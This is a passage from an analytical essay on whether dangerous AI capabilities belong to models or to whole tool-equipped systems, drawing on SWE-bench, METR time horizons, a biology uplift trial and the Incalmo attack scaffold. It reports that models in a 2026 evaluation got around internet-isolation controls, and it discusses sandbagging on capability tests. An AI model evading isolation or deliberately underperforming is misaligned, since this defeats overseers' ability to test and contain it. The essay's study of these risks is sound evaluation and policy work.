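| Simple harness, January 2026 | 54% | 76.8% (February 2026) |
| Best systems, January 2026 | 87% | 80.9% (November 2025) |
| Simple harness reaches 90% | January 2028 | by September 2026 |
| Best systems reach 90% | March 2026 | by April 2026 |

The simple-harness scores come from mini-SWE-agent, which SWE-bench describes as a minimal loop with a command shell and no other tools. Claude Opus 4.5 came first in the February run with 76.8%, according to gu-log's *SWE-bench February Exam Results Are In* (2026). Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 had reached 97% in the same harness by September. The scores for the best systems are the 80.9% that Anthropic reported for Opus 4.5, listed in There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified*, and the 93.9% given for Claude Mythos Preview in April in insidejob's *SWE-bench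 Verified* (2026).

The high forecast was about six points too high for January, and its date for reaching 90% was very close. The low forecast was 23 points too low for January, and its date for reaching 90% was at least 16 months too late. Pimpale and colleagues had predicted a 33-point difference between the two kinds of system, but for Opus 4.5 the difference between Anthropic's figure and the mini-SWE-agent figure was only four points.

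They had called the low forecast conservative and warned that reasoning models might progress faster than either forecast. Developers also began to train models heavily as agents, so a model may now test and correct its work without a harness that prompts it to. Chat ratings don't measure that skill directly, which may be why the low forecast missed it.

The comparison isn't exact, because Mini-SWE-agent has different limits on the length of a run as well as fewer tools than the harness in the forecast. SWE-bench problems also come from public software projects, so later models may have seen some of the solutions in training. That would raise scores in every harness and make the harness seem less important.

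### METR's time horizon

The best-known trend in AI agents comes from METR, a research nonprofit, which measures an agent's *time horizon* rather than a percentage score. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the time horizon as the length of task, based on how long it takes a human, that the agent completes with a given probability.

METR pays skilled people to do its tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an agent on each task six times and fits a curve to the results. If h is the 50% time horizon and t is the time a person needs, the curve has the form

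probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With h = 2 hours and β = 1, for example, the agent would complete 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work, and agents usually finish much faster than people. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so the rate on a single task can be much higher or lower. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 solved about a third on every attempt, failed about a third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest.

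All of these measurements involve tools. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, defines an agent as a model together with its harness. The people generally have the same instructions and tools as the agent, so the method compares a person with a model when both can use a computer. METR chooses a harness for each new model by testing it on a small set of practice tasks, so the harness can differ between models on the same trend line.

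### Claude Code and Codex against METR's own harnesses

METR mostly uses two harnesses, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is the simple loop also used in the science study. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before every action, several others propose actions, and further copies rate the proposals.

Critics suspected that these harnesses made the models look less capable than they would in the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI build for their own models. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested this with one model from each company. To see whether the differences could be due to chance, METR repeatedly resampled the results and recalculated the time horizons.

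| Model | METR's harness | Company's harness | Share of samples in which the company's harness did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ReAct | Claude Code | 50.7% |
| GPT-5 | Triframe | Codex | 14.5% |

Neither difference is statistically significant, though GPT-5 did somewhat better in METR's harness. One possible reason is that companies design these products for people who check in on the work. In the transcripts, GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help to a user who wasn't there.

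To check whether the company harnesses had run out of tokens, METR gave Opus 4.5 in Claude Code four times its original budget, and the horizon barely changed. A version of GPT-5 made for Codex might have done better in that harness, but METR doubts it would have more than doubled the horizon. The test covers only two models, but earlier, smaller tests also found no major improvements.

All four harnesses let the model run commands on a computer, so the result is weaker evidence about tools than about harness design. It shows only that these company harnesses added little to what METR's already provided. The difference was larger against a plainer baseline. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that GPT-5 scored about 25 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, which has only a command line. The two comparisons also used different tasks, but Triframe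 probably gave GPT-5 some of the help that Terminus-2 lacks.

### The time-horizon series in late 2026

Time horizons doubled about every seven months for several years, but have since grown faster. *METR time horizons now 10x year* calculates from METR's January 2026 figures that they were growing about tenfold a year, or doubling in less than four months.

The measurements became less certain as the models improved. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours, but *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, growing from 5 to 66 hours takes more than a year. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence of where its ability ended. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it also added a notice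 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

On November 20, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review report. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did worse on work that requires judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

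METR also describes limits that would remain even with longer tasks. Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and most are self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check. The people who do them know little about the project beforehand, so an eight-hour task is closer to a day's work for a new hire than for an experienced employee.

Two reanalyses disagree with parts of METR's method without overturning the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes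 are almost equally hard for AI. Increasing the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold. This difference can make an exponential trend speed up or slow down with no change in models or tools.

### Whole systems or tool-free models

Some forecasters extrapolate the scores of models with their tools because people use them together. A company that wants to know whether an agent can do a job next year has no reason to test it without its computer. Doing so may also distort the result if the model was trained to rely on the computer. OpenAI made a similar argument about ARC-AGI-3, where its model's reasoning was discarded.

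These forecasters can also reply that even if each tool helps only once, the gains can add up to a steady trend as long as developers find another useful tool or harness every year. The SWE-bench forecasts give this some support, because the forecast that included elaborate harnesses was much closer to the actual score than the one that didn't.

Other forecasters want tool-free trends, because a one-time gain can look like faster growth. Suppose models' horizons with an old harness would be 1, 2 and 4 hours in three successive years, but a new harness quadruples the horizon in the third year, so the published figures are 1, 2 and 16 hours. Extrapolating from the first and last figures gives fourfold growth each year and a forecast of 64 hours for the fourth. But the horizon with a fixed harness is still only doubling each year, so without another new harness the true figure will be 32 hours,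 and the error will grow every year after that.

*METR time horizons now 10x year* applies the same reasoning to training. Its author expects the recent growth to slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of developers' compute, because that share can't keep rising. Developers can likewise add access to a shell or a browser only once.

Both sides would predict the same growth rate if tools multiplied every model's horizon by the same factor. The horizons with and without tools would form parallel lines on METR's logarithmic chart, like the middle row of the invented table when read as ratios. The dispute affects predictions of growth only if the lines diverge or converge, and there is some evidence of each.

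*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured what models can do without tools or written reasoning. GPT-5.5 had a 50% horizon of about three minutes on a collection of 43 benchmarks, and this no-CoT horizon has doubled about once a year since 2019. METR's horizon, which allows tools and written reasoning, has doubled at least every seven months. So models seem to gain more from writing, tools and a harness with each generation. The comparison doesn't show how much of that comes from tools, because the no-CoT measurement also removes written reasoning and uses different tasks.

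The scores in Codex and the bare harness converged between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. Codex's advantage fell from 25 points to about 4, so the bare-harness score rose by about 21 points more than the Codex score. A forecaster who extended the bare-harness line would overestimate future progress, as in the bottom row of the invented table. But the advantage was still 12 points for GPT-5.4-mini and 15 for GPT-5.4-nano, so a newer model doesn't necessarily benefit less from Codex. The bare harness also includes a command line, so its scores don't show a tool-free trend.

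Another weakness of whole-system forecasts is that the system tested may not resemble the one used at work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overestimate the tasks that agents can do inside AI companies. He relies partly on OpenAI's own reports. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. In February, METR had estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours. OpenAI's agents also had tools, so the difference probably comes from the tasks, which are messier and harder to grade. But the success rate doubled in seven months, so Naam's case is stronger against the level of METR's horizons than against rapid growth.

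### What data would decide

Resolving the dispute requires a factorial experiment that continues over time. Evaluators would run each new model in three settings: with no tools and a large token budget, in a plain, fixed harness, and in the best harness available. They would also run older models in each new harness. If the new harness multiplies the horizons of old and new models by the same factor, its benefit is a one-time shift. If the factor is larger for newer models, tools and models reinforce each other, and a forecast from tool-free scores would be too low. A smaller factor for newer models would suggest absorption, provided the test still has tasks hard enough to show a difference.

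Parts of this experiment exist. SWE-bench's minimal harness provides a nearly constant setting, and ARC Prize now reports two series for ARC-AGI-3. But the tool-free setting works only for tasks that a model can complete with a written answer. Many of METR's tasks require running programs, so every generation of models would score zero on them without tools, and those scores would contain no information about the models' planning.

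Old models are also hard to retest. When METR introduced a larger set of tasks in January 2026, it recalculated horizons for only 14 of 33 models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) explains that some of the others were no longer publicly available, and that the oldest would have needed major changes to the harness. Evaluators would therefore have to run older models in each new harness soon after it appears, before developers withdraw the models.

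## Dangerous capability: the model's or the whole system's

Like forecasters, developers and governments can consider a model alone or with its tools when they decide what to do about a dangerous ability. Suppose a model and a piece of software can cause serious harm only when used together. A rule could restrict the model, the software, or access to the two together. Which restriction makes sense depends partly on how much the model and the software each contribute. One experiment in biology and another in computer security give some evidence on this.

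### Novices in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that together model producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Both groups used the same equipped laboratory, and nobody taught them how to do the tasks.

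One group could use the internet, but the researchers blocked language models, including the AI summaries in search engines. The other group had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

The internet-only group had the tools but not the models, so it serves as a tool-only baseline, except that a person operates the tools. The difference between the groups shows what a model adds for a novice who already has search engines, videos and a laboratory. If a video explains a technique as well as the model does, the model's explanation adds nothing to that difference, even though the model contains the knowledge.

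Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks, which was the main outcome, compared with five of the 76 people without models. The models helped more with cell culture, one of the core tasks.

| Success rate | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Cell culture, among people who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | 62.5% | 79.7% |

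Only the difference in the last row is statistically significant, and that row excludes people who dropped out, so the two groups may no longer be fully comparable. There were other signs of a modest benefit. People with models succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

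### What the wide intervals permit

The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). Given the internet group's success rate of 6.6%, this interval corresponds to a rate with models of about 1.6% to 17%.

Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the other group would succeed, a ratio of 2.15. This ratio is inside the interval, so the trial didn't rule out the effect it was designed to detect. Far fewer people succeeded than expected, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

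Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 30% of novices completed a task with the internet alone, the estimate with models would be 43%, with an interval from 22% to 79%. An effect much larger than 2.6 is therefore unlikely, but the result is consistent with anything from a small loss to more than a doubling. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one.

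The small benefit could mean that the models lacked the necessary skill or that the participants failed to elicit it, and there is some evidence for both. Two fifths of the participants who had access to models never uploaded an image for a model to analyze, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But participants who used the models more didn't do better at cell culture, and the models often gave wrong answers on a task that required analyzing genetic sequences.

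Better training for users might solve the first problem, while the second needs better models or specialized software. Hong and colleagues mention Biomni Lab, a newer biology-specific system that makes fewer such errors. They warn against using their results to estimate the worst case or the effect of models with additional tools.

A trial of such a system would need four groups, all with the internet: one with nothing else, one with a language model, one with the specialized software, and one with both. Without the software-only group, the researchers would credit the language model with anything the software could have done alone. Comparing the four groups would also show any interaction between the model and the software, like the one on BrowseComp.

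### Compared with what?

*Marginal risk* is the danger a model adds to what people could do without it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, uses this idea in its threshold for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives novices meaningful help beyond what they would get from unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.

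Hong and colleagues' control group reasonably approximates that baseline, since the internet without language models in 2025 was probably much like the internet of 2021. The match isn't exact because participants could go online for the tasks only during four-hour sessions.

A fixed baseline reveals gradual increases. If each of five successive models raises a novice's chance of success by 30% over the previous one, no single increase looks alarming, but the fifth model multiplies the chance by 3.7 compared with no model.

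The baseline also affects how much of a result counts as the model's. A baseline of tools available in 2021 excludes design software from 2025. If a novice succeeded with a language model and this software, a literal reading of the threshold would attribute the whole improvement to the model, even if the software alone would have been enough. The software-only group in the trial above would prevent this mistake.

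OpenAI does allow a moving baseline in deciding how strict its safeguards should be. If another developer releases an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and find that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's. The argument for this exception is that a safeguard accomplishes little if people can get the same help elsewhere. The conditions are meant to limit a race in which each developer cites the others as a reason to lower its standards.

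### A layer between intentions and actions

In computer security, the software around a model can make a much larger difference. In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could carry out attacks that spread across several computers. They built 40 simulated company networks, each with 22 to 50 computers and known types of security weakness. They counted an attack as successful if at least one of five attempts reached a protected computer or set of data.

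In the simpler setup, the model had a command shell and had to write every command itself. In the other, called Incalmo, the model chose from five high-level tasks, such as scanning the network, and specialized programs carried them out. Other programs tracked what the model had found and which routes were open.

| Setup | Networks on which it succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 with a command shell | 3 of 40 |
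| Claude Sonnet 4 with Incalmo | 37 of 40 |
| Ten different models with Incalmo | 6 to 9 of 10, depending on the model |
| The same ten models, without the high-level tasks | 0 of 10 |

The last two rows come from a smaller set of ten networks. In the bottom row, the models could still consult the records but had to choose from 19 more basic actions.

This can look like elicitation. Sonnet 4 could plan an attack but made mistakes carrying it out with a shell. The models that Singer and colleagues tried with the shell completed only 1% to 30% of the necessary tasks. Caldera, an established attack program with more than 1,000 built-in actions but no language model, also largely failed on the ten networks. On this reading, Sonnet 4 already had much of the dangerous ability, and an evaluator who gave it only a shell would have missed it.

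The case for supplied capability is at least as good. The specialized programs contain expert knowledge of how to do each task, including a library of known weaknesses and ways to exploit them. When Singer and colleagues replaced all of these programs with copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the system failed on all three networks they tried. When they replaced only one program, the system could still succeed, depending on which one it was. Small models also did nearly as well as large ones, which suggests the planning doesn't require much ability.

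So Incalmo seems to supply the execution and elicit the planning. It's unclear how much planning the task needs, because a language model chooses the tasks in every version of Incalmo in the paper. Caldera can't serve as the control without a language model, since it uses different software. A program that chose among the five tasks at random would be a better baseline, like the random points in geometry.

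The networks had no defenders and only known types of weakness, so the success rates don't carry over to real companies. The models tested are also old. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* said the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, then an upcoming model. Models that can write the detailed commands reliably would need Incalmo less, just as GPT-2 Small no longer needed a calculator after learning multiplication. If that has happened, testing a model with Incalmo in 2025 gave an early indication of what later models could do with ordinary tools.

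### What a "tool-augmented model" can do

OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, but some apply to a model with tools. The first part of the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold covers what "a tool-augmented model" can do without human intervention. The second part refers only to a "model", although carrying out attacks also requires tools. In biology, a model can reach the Critical level if, when connected to tools and equipment, it can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human help. By these definitions, a model can have a dangerous capability even if tools supply most of it.

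OpenAI's testing rules are consistent with this. The company tests versions of its models that almost never refuse, at their most capable settings and with the best harnesses available at the time. If it plans to release a model's weights, it may also fine-tune the model, because outsiders could do the same. Its biology tests cover both the information a model gives and the model's ability to work directly with relevant tools.

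The framework also covers some changes to a system. OpenAI applies it to agents that substantially extend what AI can do, and to existing models when significant new features make an earlier assessment out of date. This wording dates from April 2025, and the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

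OpenAI's *Trustworthy third party evaluations foundations* recommends that outside evaluators match the harness to the claim they are making. An evaluator who wants to show a system's strongest performance should use the tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use, and should report both. OpenAI adds that a harness that saves progress and retries failed actions may let a model finish a long task that it never finishes with a simpler harness.

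That observation matters for a dispute over OpenAI's own rules. The framework requires safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) before large-scale internal use of models at the High level in cybersecurity. Part of the risk it describes arises "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. According to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), critics accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the required safeguards. OpenAI replied that the safeguards apply only to models with both High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy, and that this model had not shown long-range autonomy.

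How long a model can work alone depends on its harness as well as its weights, so a finding that the model lacks long-range autonomy means little unless the developer also reports the harness it used.

### When testing can set an upper limit

OpenAI treats each round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because harnesses keep improving. But a developer deciding whether to release a model needs an upper bound. Testing can provide one if the testers' skill with the model, time and tools at least match those of anyone who might misuse it, and if conditions don't change afterwards.

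Hong and colleagues' trial estimates what ordinary novices achieve with four hours of training in using language models. It doesn't give an upper bound for novices and wasn't meant to. That would require people who are equally new to biology but unusually good at using models, along with the best tools a novice could get.

Whether conditions stay the same depends on who holds the weights. If a developer keeps them on its own servers, it can repeat its tests when a better harness appears and restrict the model if the results are worse. Once it publishes the weights, it can still repeat the tests but can't take the model back, so its testers would have to match everyone who might ever build a tool for the model, including people using methods not yet invented.

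Tests may also underestimate what a model could do on its own initiative. The model may deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging, and skilled testers could mistake this for inability. Or it may imitate the way people do a task when it could do better another way.

Fine-tuning on similar tasks can correct underperformance if the model also underperforms during training and the scoring rule penalizes it. In Hofstätter and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning recovered a hidden coding skill that prompting had missed. But fine-tuning may have no effect if the model underperforms only on one crucial task and the training includes nothing like it. Fine-tuning a model without its tools can also miss capabilities the tools would supply.

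A safety margin can allow for some of this uncertainty. If a developer considers a score of 50% on a test dangerous and its model scores 35%, the margin is 15 points. That would cover the 8.5 to 13 points that a fuller harness added in Zhang, Xu and colleagues' coding experiment, but not the 36 points that GPT-6 Astra gained on ARC-AGI-3 at maximum effort when the harness kept its reasoning. A suitable margin therefore depends on both how accurate the test is and how much harnesses have changed scores on similar tasks.

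### The case for regulating models

One reason to attribute the danger to the model is that tools are cheap and spread easily. Singer and colleagues published Incalmo's code, and their most expensive run cost only about $15 in model use. Anyone with access to a suitable model can add such a tool later, without the developer's knowledge. Far fewer people develop leading models than build software around them, so regulators have fewer organizations to supervise if they focus on models. On this view, a developer should assume that users will have the best tools and judge the model by what it can do with them.

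The Incalmo results also show a weakness of this approach. If regulators rated models by their success with Incalmo, GPT-4o mini would be in nearly the same class as Claude Sonnet 4. A rule that restricts every model that is dangerous with the best tool might cover many small models, while a rule that restricts only the largest models would leave the danger in place. In such a case, it might be better to restrict the tool, if it weren't already public. Singer and colleagues defend publishing it, arguing that such software has historically helped defenders more than attackers. They also informed the main model developers so that the companies could watch for misuse.

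Tests with the best tools can still be useful if evaluators also report results with ordinary tools. A model that succeeds with a plain shell is dangerous in more people's hands than one that needs Incalmo, even if both succeed with Incalmo.

A recent proposal by OpenAI's leaders comes closer to judging the model alone. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want the industry to limit how far AI may surpass human abilities. They suggest measuring this partly by *perplexity*, which indicates how badly a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Higher probabilities for the correct tokens mean a lower perplexity.

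Perplexity has the advantage that a developer can't change it by choosing a different harness, but for the same reason it doesn't measure what a harness adds. Astra scored very differently in ARC Prize's two harnesses, although its weights, and so its perplexity on a given text, were presumably the same in both. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between companies. Altman and Brockman propose combining perplexity with other evaluations, which would have to measure the effect of tools.

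### The case for regulating systems

The main argument for attributing the danger to the whole system is that people can control what a model has access to. A model that can send email, run programs and spend money can do more harm than the same model in a chat window. Its operator can limit those permissions without knowing exactly what the model is capable of.

OpenAI uses this approach for its own models. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* summarizes OpenAI's November 2026 statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI now keeps its most advanced models off the live internet during training. Once a model is in internal use, employees can give it access to the wider internet, company messages, code and internal systems, and OpenAI acknowledges that this increases the risk. The weights may be the same before and after, so the added risk comes from the access.

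But restrictions on access can fail. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how models in a July 2026 cybersecurity evaluation got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. A more capable model may be better at finding such gaps, so the operator must also test the model to decide how much to rely on the restrictions. OpenAI's response combines restricted access with monitoring and a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. These measures work only while the operator controls the computers running the model. Someone who downloads published weights can give the model any tools and permissions they like.

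The European Union's AI Act regulates both models and systems. Under the Act, a general-purpose model becomes part of an AI system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. A *provider* develops a model or system and puts it on the market, while a *deployer* uses a system in its work. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate those models and reduce large-scale risks. For certain high-risk uses, deployers have separate duties, such as having people oversee the system.

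The Act identifies the most capable models primarily by the amount of computation used in training, which is a property of the model alone. Regulators may also consider other criteria, including the tools the model can access. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate policy for models covered by the Act, uses the Act's compute thresholds. The Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on them.

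This division of duties makes testing harder for both parties. A provider can test its model with refusals removed, but it can't know every database, account or machine that customers will connect. A deployer knows what it has connected, but it usually can't get a version of the model without refusals and may not have the staff to run such tests. A company that connects a model to its payment system, for example, might need the provider to test that combination, or to share enough results for the company to judge the danger.
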